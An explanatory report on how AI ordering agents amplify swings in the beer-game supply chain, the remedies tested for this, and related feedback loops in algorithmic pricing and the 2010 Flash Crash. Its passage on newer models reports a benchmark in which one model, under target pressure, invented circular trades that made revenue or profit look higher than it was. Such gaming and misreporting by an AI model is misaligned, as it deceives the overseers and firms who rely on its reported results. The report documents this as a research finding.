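A ratio above 1 means the runs differ more at this stage than at the one below it. Suppose that in week 15 the retailer orders 7 cases in one run, 8 in another and 9 in a third, while the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. The wholesaler's orders are four times as spread out, so the ratio of the variances is 16.

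The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how orders vary across the weeks of a single game, while the agent bullwhip concerns how they vary between runs. A chain can have one without the other. If the forgetful player and her equally forgetful supplier were programs that followed a formula, their orders would swing wildly from week to week, but the swings would be the same in every run, so there would be no agent bullwhip.

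The differences between runs can also grow over time at a single stage, and Long and colleagues include this in their definition. Their charts of orders from Qwen-3 4B, the steadiest of their three models, show both kinds of growth. In week 15, the retailer's orders are nearly the same in every run, and the spread widens at each stage up to the distributor and the factory. The distributor's spread also widens over time.

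The delays help explain why. Imagine two runs that are identical until the wholesaler orders 8 cases in one and 12 in the other. The distributor then has different orders to fill, and a few weeks later the wholesaler has different amounts of stock. From then on, the agents face different situations in the two runs, so they would probably keep ordering different amounts even if they never made another random choice.

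Long and colleagues call this a serious risk for companies, because an automated chain that is cheap on average may still have an occasional disastrous run. The worry is reasonable, but the student teams' costs varied even more. The standard deviation of their costs over 25 weeks was 90% of the average, after the researchers left out one team whose costs had reached $79,878.50.

The students' results differ partly because the students were different people, and a company can learn which of its managers order sensibly. But the agents' results differ even though the software was the same every time, so a company that tests its system once and gets a run costing $1,000 can't assume the next run will be similar.

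### Variation from customers and variation from the agents

In a real chain, customers don't buy the same amounts each time, so orders vary for two reasons. Long and colleagues separate them with a standard formula from statistics:

total variance = variance of the average order under each demand pattern + average variance within each demand pattern.

The first term is the variation that the agents pass on from customers. The second is the variation that the agents create themselves.

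Suppose demand follows either a quiet pattern or a busy one, with equal probability. Under the quiet pattern, the factory's order in week 10 is 4 cases in half the runs and 8 in the other half. Under the busy pattern, it is 8 cases in half the runs and 20 in the other half.

| | Possible orders | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 4 or 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Busy | 8 or 20 | 14 | 36 |

The part of the variance that comes from customers is 16, the variance of the two averages, 6 and 14. The part that comes from the agents is 20, the average of the two variances, 4 and 36. These add up to 36, which is also the variance of all four orders calculated directly. In this example, more than half of the variation would remain even with perfect knowledge of customer demand.

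Long and colleagues call upstream growth in the variation caused by customers the *demand bullwhip*, and upstream growth in the variation caused by agents the *decision bullwhip*. Customer demand followed the same pattern in all 30 of their runs, so by this formula all of the variation between runs came from the agents. But the jump in demand from 4 to 8 cases might still have triggered that variation, because an agent faces a harder decision when its stock is falling than when it is steady.

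So they ran the chain again with customers buying 4 cases every week. The orders still differed between runs, and the differences still grew upstream and over time, so the agents were inconsistent even without a change in demand. The constant-demand experiment with people had a similar result, but those players were told in advance that demand would never change. The retailer instructions that Long and colleagues published don't include this information, so an agent could sensibly have ordered a little extra in case demand rose. That would explain some spare stock, but not why identical agents made different choices.

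#### How a small inconsistency grows

Long and colleagues also worked out how this could happen in a simplified chain where each stage follows an order-up-to rule. Its target is a multiple of its forecast, which it updates each week by moving part of the way towards the latest order, plus a random error that represents the agent's inconsistency.

Suppose a stage sets its target one case too high this week and gets it right next week. It orders one case too many this week and one too few next week. Each error changes two orders, so the variance of the orders is twice the variance of the errors, even at the first stage.

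The supplier then treats these orders as information about demand. Long and colleagues prove that each further stage multiplies the variance it receives by at least

G = 1 + 2ab + 2a²b² / (2 − b),

where a is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers and b is the fraction by which the forecast moves towards the latest order. (The paper uses Greek letters.) With a three-week wait, a is usually 4. If b is a quarter, G is about 4.1.

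If every stage makes errors with a standard deviation of one case, the variance of orders is at least 2 at the retailer, 10 at the wholesaler, 45 at the distributor and 187 at the factory. The factory's orders then have a standard deviation of nearly 14 cases, even if customers buy the same amount every week.

These numbers are only illustrative, because the simplified chain allows negative orders and assumes that errors at different stages are unrelated, though four copies of the same model might well make similar mistakes. A slower forecast would also help a lot. If b were close to zero, G would be close to 1, and the variances would be about 2, 4, 6 and 8.

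Every stage in this model counts all the cases it has on order (a supply-line weight of 1, in Sterman's terms). The differences between runs still grow at each stage, so a bullwhip effect among agents is not evidence that they are failing to count what they have already ordered.

### Do other models behave the same way?

In August 2025, *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues) tested five models on several inventory problems. All five produced a bullwhip effect in the beer game. The paper measures the effect by dividing the standard deviation of orders at one stage by that at the stage below. It calls this ratio beta, but the ratio is unrelated to the supply-line weight. The worst model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had ratios of 19 and 29 in the two comparisons the paper reports.

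These ratios are far higher than in Sterman's games, where the standard deviation of the factory's orders was only about 2.4 times the retailer's, across the whole chain. But a ratio can also be high because the downstream stage hardly varies its orders, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the upstream orders were very large.

The same researchers gave each model a simpler problem with no supply chain, in which a seller orders stock for a single day and anything left over is worthless. If the profit on each sale is high, it makes sense to order more than average demand. People tend to order too close to the average, and so did most of the models.

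Zhao and colleagues score this from 0, for the best order, to 1, for an order equal to average demand. If average demand is 150 and the best order is 225, a score of 0.4 means an order of 195. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.4 and GPT-4o scored 0.9 to 1. DeepSeek-V3 scored nearly 1.4, which means its orders were on the opposite side of average demand from the best order. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no bias toward the average. The models were less likely than people to chase demand by ordering more just because the previous day had been busy.

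Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, found a similar bias in other models. GPT-4 ordered an average of 184 when the best order was 225, and 171 when it was 75.

You might expect a model that handles a single order well to do well in a chain too. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the best of the five at the one-day problem and the worst in the beer game. The models' average costs per period in two of the other tests from *AIM-Bench* point the same way:

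| | Beer game | One stock with uncertain demand and delivery times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.72 | 794 |
| GPT-4o | 15.14 | 1,090 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.71 | 332 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 21.28 | 649 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30.38 | 542 |

The two models with the lowest costs in the beer game had the highest costs when managing a single stock. With only five models, this could be a coincidence, but a company shouldn't choose an agent for a supply chain based on how it manages a single warehouse.

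#### Are they like human teams?

In April 2026, Jiang and colleagues published results for four language models playing the game with random demand. They ran each kind of chain 32 times, with each run lasting 20 weeks. Orders became significantly more variable upstream for every model. The table shows the variance of orders without shared information, next to results from people at two American universities in an earlier replication of Croson and Donohue's experiment.

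| | Median variance | Average variance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 14 | 31 |
| People, UTD | 20 | 8,434 |
| People, UW-Madison | 31 | 1,148 |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which are reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, ordered more steadily than DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1. The median human game at UTD was about as erratic as the median game between copies of either of these weaker models. But a few human games were so erratic that they raised the human average to hundreds of times the average for even the weaker models.

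Zhang and colleagues also found that language models tend to give answers too similar to one another to pass for those of a group of people. Their October 2025 report covered 11 older models, none of them reasoning models, in nine well-known experiments on business decisions. The models often reproduced the direction of a human bias but not the range of human answers.

The beer game was one of the hardest experiments for the models to reproduce. Croson and Donohue had found that people ordered more steadily when they could see everyone's stock. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini clearly did the same. One passage in the paper also lists the largest Llama model, but the paper's tables show that it failed. With GPT-4, the retailer and wholesaler became steadier, while the distributor and factory became more erratic. In the human experiment, the distributors and factories were the main beneficiaries.

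By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that shared stock data steadied the orders of all four of their models. Some of this disagreement comes from different thresholds for statistical significance. Zhang and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01, which only one of the four results from Jiang and colleagues would meet. But that result was for DeepSeek-V3, which failed in the earlier study. The two teams used different instructions, shared slightly different data and ran different numbers of games, so it is hard to say what changed the outcome.

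*A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm*, a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, reports a more optimistic result, with language models quickly reaching rational, stable behaviour in inventory management. Models told to avoid risk built up as much stock as they could, while those told to be neutral or adventurous behaved much like models given no such instructions. Steady orders aren't necessarily good, though, since an agent that always orders too much would also look stable.

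#### Adding one better agent

A company might upgrade its agents one at a time, starting with the stage that seems to need it most. Jiang and colleagues tested this by putting one reasoning model into a chain of weaker ones. When they upgraded the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory, that stage's costs fell, but the chain's total cost rose. Upgrading the retailer helped a little.

Upgrading all four stages worked much better. It cut the total cost from $751 to $487 in the DeepSeek chain and from $642 to $567 in the GPT chain.

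The researchers attribute the bad results to the stronger agent acting in its own interest with no view of the rest of the chain. That seems plausible, since they had asked each agent to keep its own costs down. The results also resemble those of Edali and Yasarcan's simulations, in which a wholesaler using the textbook rule made things far worse for three average teammates. A conference abstract from the same group, *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* (2026), reports the same experiments more briefly, so it isn't independent support.

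In May 2026, the group presented another experiment that seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) started with a chain of four copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small and rather erratic model. They replaced two neighbouring agents with copies of either DeepSeek-V3.1 or Qwen 2.5-32B and let those two see each other's data. The chain became about as steady as one run entirely by Qwen.

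Both findings can be right because the experiments differed. The first upgraded one agent and found that the total cost rose, while the second upgraded two agents, let them share information, and reported how much orders varied. We can't tell from the second experiment what would have happened if the two upgraded agents had been unable to see each other's data.

### Do the models forget their supply line?

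People and language models can produce the same swings in orders for different reasons. Models play the same game as Sterman's players, their orders swing in a similar way, and they were trained on a great deal of human writing, but these similarities don't show that they make the same mistake.

The researchers disagree about the cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute the bullwhip effect in their tests to agents overestimating demand. Long and colleagues mention overreaction to backlogs and neglect of beer on order. Neither group measured how much weight the agents gave to beer on order.

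Jiang and colleagues come closest to doing so. For each agent in each game, they estimated how its orders changed when it had one more case in stock and when it had one more case on order. An agent that counts its whole supply line should cut its order by the same amount in both situations. The agents tended to respond less to beer on order than to beer in stock, and the difference was highly significant for all four models and for every mixture of weak and strong agents (p < 0.001). The written rule, which subtracts beer on order by design, did not show this difference in the same test, so the method doesn't find the error everywhere.

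This is good evidence that the agents underweighted their supply lines, but it doesn't show by how much. Suppose an agent cuts its order by 0.30 cases for each extra case in stock and by 0.27 for each extra case on order. Its supply-line weight is 0.9, so it barely underweights its supply line. Another agent responds the same way to stock but ignores cases on order, so its weight is 0. Jiang and colleagues tested only which number was larger, so their test gives the same result for both agents.

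They report p-values but not the weights, and there seems to be no published estimate of beta for a language model. For people, Sterman's average was 0.34, and the medians in the constant-demand experiment were between 0.08 and 0.24. We don't know whether the models' values are higher or lower than these.

An agent may also neglect its supply line because it doesn't know what is there. The retailer in Long and colleagues' game always sees its last order and its last delivery, but the total on order is an optional part of the text. An agent that doesn't receive this total and can't look up its earlier orders can't work it out, which is a different problem from that of human players who ignored a number on the screen. The researchers found that giving agents such figures helped little and often made the swings worse, so missing information is unlikely to be the full explanation.

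This question should be easier to settle for software than for people, because a person would soon notice the point of repeated questions and a model that starts afresh each time would not. A researcher could describe a stage with 4 cases in stock and nothing on order, ask the same model for an order a hundred times, and then do the same with 8 or 16 cases on order. If the average order hardly changes, the model is ignoring its supply line. If the average changes by the right amount but individual orders vary widely, the model is accounting for the delay but ordering inconsistently.

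### Newer models

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and there have been several generations since. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut the cost of a chain by 70%, so we can't assume that the newest models order like the ones above.

Some more recent benchmarks include similar tests. *EnterpriseBench* (September 2026) has a 25-week beer game and scores models by total cost. That score would show whether a newer model achieves a lower cost, but not whether it accounts for its supply line or how much its play would vary between games.

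*CoffeeBench* (2026) has six agents manage a simulated coffee supply chain over 90 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made far more money than the other models, selling a lot at a high profit. When pressured to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra came up with circular trades that made revenue or profit look higher than it was. These trades needed a willing partner, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part. The same agent could therefore report very different results depending on who else was in the chain, and a supervisor who looked only at earnings might mistake circular trades for good management.

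The most recent comparison with a simple rule is *AutoVend* (October 2026), which tested five language models on managing 20 vending sites for 180 simulated days, with shared stock and delivery delays. Four did worse than a program that followed a standard inventory rule. The test doesn't measure the bullwhip effect among agents, because a vending business has no wholesaler or distributor to amplify its orders, but most of the models struggled even without three other agents placing orders.

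## What makes a chain of AI agents steadier?

Long and colleagues tried several ways of making their AI-run chains cheaper and more predictable. They tested reliability mainly with Qwen-3 4B, the best of their three models. The table compares the two most effective methods with the unmodified chain over 30 runs of the 25-week game.

| | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Worst run |
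|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Spending cap | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Joint training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

(The paper gives the effect of the cap in percentages, a 22% lower average and a 45% lower maximum, so those dollar figures are approximate.)

### A spending cap

A *guardrail* is a fixed limit on what an automated agent may do. Here, each agent had a budget for the whole game, set at twice total customer demand, and could not place an order it couldn't pay for. Customers bought 184 cases over the 25 weeks, so if one unit of budget buys one case, each agent could order up to 368 cases, or nearly 15 a week on average.

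*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article for managers by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, describes the budget cap as a brake. An agent that has run out of stock may try to place an enormous order, and the cap forces it to place a smaller one, so its supplier has less to overreact to. The cap doesn't make the agent any better at working out what to order.

In the 20-week game, the cap cut average cost by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, 39% for GPT-4o mini and a quarter for GPT-5 mini, but by only 3% for Qwen-3 4B, from $728 to $708. Qwen's 22% reduction in the reliability test comes from the longer game, where the cap cut its average cost from $1,585 to about $1,240. The larger saving in the longer game fits the finding that differences between runs grow over time.

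Some of the saving may also come from the way the game ends. A budget for the whole game is most likely to run out in the last few weeks. An agent that then stops ordering places less demand on its supplier. Any shortage this causes at its own stage may appear only after week 25, when costs are no longer counted, though a real company would have to pay for it.

#### What should the limit count?

We can try other limits on the forgetful player, who ignores beer she has ordered but not yet received. As before, demand rises from 4 to 8 cases a week, deliveries take three weeks, and she wants 12 cases in stock.

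| Limit | Largest order | Largest stock | Cost over 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 32 | $86 |
| 12 cases a week | 12 | 20 | $62 |
| 9 cases a week | 9 | 10 | $33.50 |
| 28 cases in stock and on order | 12 | 8 | $26 |

With a limit of 12 cases a week, she makes the same mistake on a smaller scale, and her orders keep swinging. A limit of 9 works much better, but only because it happens to be just above what customers buy. If they started buying 10 cases a week, she would fall one case further behind every week until someone raised the limit.

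The last limit covers her stock, her supply line and the new order together, with any backlog counted as negative stock. Because the limit includes the beer she forgets, she places exactly the same orders as the counting player. If customers started buying 10 cases a week, her backlog would settle at 2 cases.

The managers' article suggests another kind of limit, which blocks new orders once stock passes a threshold. That wouldn't have prevented her glut, because her stock was nearly empty when she placed the orders that caused it.

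Long and colleagues tested only the budget, so we don't know how language models would behave under these other limits. The limit of 28 cases also leaves the forgetful player with nothing to decide, because she ends up following an order-up-to rule. A company that knew the right number could apply that rule without a language model.

#### Setting a cap before demand is known

The researchers could set the budget at twice total demand because they had chosen the demand themselves, but a supervisor has to set it before she knows the demand. Suppose she sets it in week 4, when customers have bought 4 cases every week. She expects them to buy 100 cases over 25 weeks and allows each agent 200. Demand then rises to 8 cases a week and customers buy 184 in total, which leaves each agent only 16 cases for rebuilding stock. If demand had risen to 12 cases a week instead, even agents that ordered exactly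 what customers bought would have used up their budgets in week 20.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that a loose cap gives little protection against extreme orders, while a tight one stops agents from responding to a real change in demand. Someone would have to revise the cap as demand changed, and that person could make the same mistakes as a player. For example, a supervisor might raise every cap during a shortage, just when the agents are most likely to over-order.

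### Asking the model a hundred times

A model's orders may vary because it picks its words partly at random. Long and colleagues tried to reduce this variation by asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer. The runs still differed widely from one another, and extreme orders still occurred. Taking the median answer gave similar results.

They conclude that the model's ordering rule causes the trouble, not random noise. Voting can't fix a poor rule. Suppose an agent has 4 cases in stock and 16 on order and should order 8, but it usually ignores the supply line and answers 16. A single answer will sometimes be right by luck, but a vote over 100 answers will almost always be 16.

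But this doesn't explain why the runs still differed. An agent that reliably gave the same wrong answer would produce the same bad game every time, as the forgetful player does.

Close votes may be part of the reason. Suppose a model orders 8 cases in 55% of its answers and 12 cases in the other 45%. With ties split evenly, a majority vote over 10 answers picks 12 cases 38% of the time, and a vote over 100 answers still picks 12 cases 16% of the time. Four agents place 100 orders in a 25-week game, so even a few close decisions can make two runs diverge. Similarly, in Long and colleagues' simplified chain, any inconsistency that remains after voting still grows as it moves upstream.

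These results appear as charts of orders, without costs, so a modest benefit is hard to rule out. Any benefit would have to justify the expense of querying the model 10,000 times in a single game, 100 times for each of 100 orders.

### Training one model for the whole chain

Besides voting, which leaves the model unchanged, Long and colleagues also trained the model by letting it practise. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that compares games with one another instead of predicting how good each situation is. This suits the beer game, where the cost of an order may not appear for weeks.

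In each round of training, the current model plays a group of simulated games, running all four stages. Each order gets a score, which is the cost that followed it with the sign reversed, so that a lower cost means a higher score. The method then works out

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores,

where the average and the standard deviation cover orders by the same stage in the same week of the other games as well as this one.

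Suppose the group has four games, and the costs that follow the wholesaler's order in week 10 are $100, $120, $140 and $200. The average is $140 and the standard deviation is about $37, so the advantages are about 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. Training makes the model more likely to place orders like those in the two cheapest games and less likely to place one like that in the most expensive game. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point.

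The practice games used random demand, with averages from 5 to 20 cases a week. The researchers then tested the model on the usual jump from 4 to 8 cases, so it hadn't simply memorised the test. Each stage ran its own copy of the model and, as before, saw only its local information.

Joint training cut the average cost by 40%, and even the worst run with training cost less than the average run without it. No stage ever ordered 100 cases or more in a week, but that threshold is far above the 8 cases that customers buy. Adding the spending cap to the trained model improved results only slightly.

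The trained chain is still not especially good at the game. Its average cost is $952, while a team that copied each incoming order would pay roughly $528.

Long and colleagues take the result as evidence that most of the inconsistency came from a lack of specialised training and isn't an unavoidable feature of language models. That is probably right. But this kind of training can also make a model's answers less varied, so more similar runs don't necessarily mean that the model has learned a better rule. The lower average cost is better evidence that it has.

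#### Training each stage separately

The researchers also trained four separate models, one for each stage, using only that stage's costs and experience. Orders varied slightly less than without training, but extreme orders remained, and the chain's average cost was higher. A company that let each department train its own agent could therefore spend money on training and make the whole chain perform worse.

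Long and colleagues blame the local objective. They describe joint training as using the costs of the whole chain, and they tried that. But the version that worked best, and whose results they report, scored each order by the later costs of the stage that placed it. So both the jointly and separately trained agents learned from their own stage's costs. The clearest difference is that the joint version pooled the experience of all four stages in a single model.

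Sharing a model might help for several reasons. A shared model has four times as much experience to learn from in each game, and that experience covers more kinds of situation. When it learns to order more steadily as a wholesaler, the distributor that has to fill those orders may also improve at the same time. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Sharing a model isn't always enough, either. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, one of the two reinforcement learners also used a shared model and rewarded each stage for its own profit, and its orders still became more variable upstream.

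#### Who could do this?

Joint training requires computing power and a model whose internal parameters the company can change. Long and colleagues note that the second requirement rules out closed models such as GPT. Joint training also requires cost information from every stage. A company that owns its whole chain may have this information, but four independent firms would have to share their costs of holding stock and delivering late with one another or with someone they all trust. A supplier may not want its customers to know these costs.

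In the experiment, a simulator supplied all of this information, and the costs and delays were the same in training and in the test. In a real chain, someone would have to build a simulator that resembled the chain closely enough, and all four firms would have to agree to use the resulting model. Long and colleagues tested the trained model only with copies of itself. The results from mixed chains in the previous section suggest that if one firm kept its old agent, the others might no longer do well.

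### Telling the agents more

Sharing information doesn't require changing the model. Long and colleagues added a central program, which they call an orchestrator, that could see the whole chain and pass selected facts to the agents but did not place orders.

Costs fell for all four models tested when every stage was told how much customers were buying that week, by 7% for Qwen-3 4B, 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for GPT-4o mini. This might help because a wholesaler who receives an order for 12 cases and knows that customers bought only 8 has reason to suspect that the retailer is rebuilding its stock.

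The benefit of adding customer demand overlaps with that of the spending cap. For GPT-5 mini, the cap alone lowered the cost of the 20-week game to $1,608, and adding customer demand lowered it only to $1,596. Llama 4 Maverick gained more from the addition, which lowered its cost from $1,235 with the cap alone to $1,063.

More information sometimes led to worse results. Five weeks of demand history with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the stronger models did worse with it than with the current week's demand alone. Data on stock and on beer in the supply line helped little and often made the swings worse. The researchers suggest that the extra data distracted the agents. They give no figures for the stock and supply-line data and report only average costs for customer demand, so the results don't show whether sharing information made the runs more alike.

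Jiang and colleagues found that stock data did help. When every agent could see the stock and backlog of all four stages, costs fell for every model:

| | Cost without sharing | Cost with sharing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $751 | $585 | −22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $487 | $407 | −16% |
| GPT-4.1 | $642 | $586 | −9% |
| GPT-5 | $567 | $412 | −27% |

Very erratic games also seem to have become rarer, especially with GPT-5. The standard deviation of its order variances fell from 46 to 9.

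The two groups of researchers used different models and different demand, and seeing that another stage has run out of stock isn't the same as seeing more figures about your own stage. Jiang and colleagues also gave the agents they compared different instructions. The agents with shared data were told to use it to make "globally optimal decisions", while the others were told to rely solely on their own local state, so some of the improvement may have come from asking the agents to think about the whole chain. A researcher could test this by giving both groups of agents the same request and showing the data to only one.

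In every chain tested, the agents still gave beer on order less weight than beer in stock, so the improvement didn't come from agents learning to count their supply lines properly.

#### Sharing with one neighbour

Firms often won't share all their data because they don't fully trust one another and worry about leaks. In their second experiment, Jiang and colleagues let only two neighbouring stages see each other's data and found benefits comparable to those of full sharing. They tested three open models and each of the three possible pairs of neighbours. If the result holds in real chains, it would be useful because two firms can agree to share data much more easily than four.

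Agents can also share their plans. In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025), each agent tells its neighbours how its order would change if conditions changed. A wholesaler might order 12 cases and add that it would order only 8 if its stock were back to normal. Its supplier can then tell that the larger order is a one-time correction, which an ordinary order slip wouldn't show.

In the beer game, the protocol cut the chain's cost from $7,300 to $4,251, and orders settled within three or four rounds after demand changed, instead of more than ten. The agents in the comparison group already shared their orders and explained their reasoning in ordinary text, so the improvement didn't come just from letting agents communicate.

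The messages are useful only if they are accurate. An agent may be unable to predict how it would respond to a new situation, and in a real shortage a firm may benefit from exaggerating what it needs. Jiang and colleagues also mention research on agents that negotiate until they reach a consensus. Independent firms might find that harder to accept than sharing data, because an agent may have to agree to an order that helps the chain but hurts its own firm.

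### Changing the instructions

Rewriting an agent's instructions is cheaper than any of this. Long and colleagues replaced the goal of minimising total costs with that of minimising the weighted average of backlog and holding costs. The two goals mean much the same thing in this game, but the change made a large difference to some models. These are the average costs over 20 weeks:

| | Original goal | Reworded goal | Change |
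|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $3,956 | −44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $7,093 | $4,734 | −33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,758 | −15% |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $2,620 | +22% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | $1,236 | +70% |

The paper calls the effect on the more advanced models negligible, which doesn't match its figures. GPT-5 mini's costs vary so much between runs that its increase could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Qwen's increase, unless Qwen's costs varied far more in these runs than in the longer game.

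In *Socratic Iterative Reasoning* (Boussioux, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people guided GPT-4o through a structured dialogue and gradually refined its prompts. In 36-week games, this reduced costs and the variability of orders, especially at the distributor and the factory. It worked better than telling the model to reason step by step or giving it reference material to look up.

This approach needs someone who understands supply chains well enough to recognise bad reasoning, but it needs no access to the model's parameters and no data from other firms. However, instructions that work for one model may not work for another. The rewording that nearly halved GPT-4o mini's costs raised Qwen's by 70%, so a company would have to retest its instructions on the whole chain, over many runs, each time it changed the model.

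## Do trading and pricing algorithms amplify one another in the same way?

The agents in the last two sections ordered beer along a fixed chain and waited weeks for each delivery. *Coupled agents*, whose outputs become one another's inputs, also set prices in online shops and trade in financial markets, where they can react to one another without a chain or a long wait. They have sometimes produced extreme results there too.

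### Two sellers and a book about flies

In 2011, someone in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print reference book, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones cost more than a million dollars each. Eisen tracked the prices and described them in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post that the AI Incident Database reprints.

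Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684,

which is a rise of about 26.8%. At that rate, prices double about every three days. The table starts from profnath's price on the day of the discovery and applies the two rules.

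| | Profnath | Bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| After one round | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| After two rounds | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

Eisen saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57, less than two dollars from the last figure.

Prices peaked on 18 April, when the more expensive copy was listed at $23,698,655.93. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed it to $134.97, presumably because someone had noticed. If nobody had changed the pricing rules, the price would have climbed back to its peak in about 51 rounds, or roughly seven weeks.

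Each seller had a plausible reason for its rule. Profnath apparently wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if a customer ordered one, so it had to charge more than profnath to make a profit. Either rule would be harmless if the competitor's price were fixed, but together they push prices up whenever the product of the two multipliers is above 1. With profnath undercutting by 0.17%, bordeebook could have added only about 0.17% before prices began to rise.

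A price ceiling in either program would have stopped this. If profnath's program had been capped at $200, bordeebook's price would have stopped rising at about $254.

This loop can occur without stock, delivery delays or forgotten orders. The prices keep rising rather than swinging like orders in the beer game, because nothing in either rule pushes them back down.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint explanation that autumn. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of it.

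The regulators trace the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and was then worth a little over $50,000. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the value of offers to buy E-minis had fallen by 55% since early morning.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale was going.

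Tying sales to volume makes some sense, since a busy market can usually take larger orders. The company sold 75,000 contracts this way in about 20 minutes. When it had made a sale of this size before, it combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

Some of the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and avoid holding much. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 while prices were falling.

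With too few other buyers around, high-frequency traders began to trade rapidly with one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. The price dropped another 1.7% in about the same 15 seconds.

This trading raised the volume, which the selling program used to set its pace. The regulators found that the program sped up even though buyers had arguably not yet absorbed the contracts it had already sold.

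#### How selling can feed on volume

A simplified example shows how this kind of feedback works. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the first sale. Then

volume this minute = 10,000 + m × 0.09 × volume last minute.

| Times each contract changes hands | Volume per minute settles at | Program sells per minute |
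|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 18,182 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | keeps rising | keeps rising |

Here 0.09 × m plays the same role as the product of the booksellers' multipliers. At 12 trades per contract, 0.09 × m is 1.08, so each minute's selling creates enough volume to trigger even more selling in the next.

These numbers are invented, and much of the extra volume on 6 May came from people and programs trading for other reasons. But the example shows that the program's share of the volume can stay at 9% while its sales grow without limit.

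#### Did the fast traders behave unusually?

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They classified 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These 16 were responsible for about 34% of trading on the three earlier days.

The group's combined holdings did not exceed about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Including the slower firms that also bought and sold all day, the total stayed below 6,000. Other buyers therefore had to take most of the 75,000 contracts being sold.

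Kirilenko and colleagues then compared changes in the traders' holdings with changes in the price, second by second. They found little evidence that the relationship between the two changed for high-frequency traders as prices fell, but it did change for the slower firms.

In a 2011 draft of the same paper, the team had concluded that high-frequency traders didn't trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse. Both findings can be right. Selling unwanted contracts quickly does little harm when there are plenty of buyers, but it can do a lot when there are hardly any. If so, someone who had watched one of these programs on 3, 4 and 5 May would have seen the behaviour that later contributed to the crash but had no reason to worry about it.

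### Who caused the crash?

The regulators' first explanation centred on the mutual-fund company's program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m., or roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in about the next six minutes, at more than twice that pace, but by then buyers had come back and prices were rising rapidly. So the program's selling can't be the whole explanation.

In 2015, the CFTC alleged that Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, had also contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. He used *spoofing*, which means placing orders you intend to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. His software kept four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer, and moved them whenever the market moved so that almost none were filled.

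The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes what Sarao admitted. On the day of the crash, the software ran for more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times, but traded only 81 contracts. Its orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders on the book. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in a separate criminal case. His sentence was a year of home detention, after he had spent four months in a London jail and helped prosecutors with other cases, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

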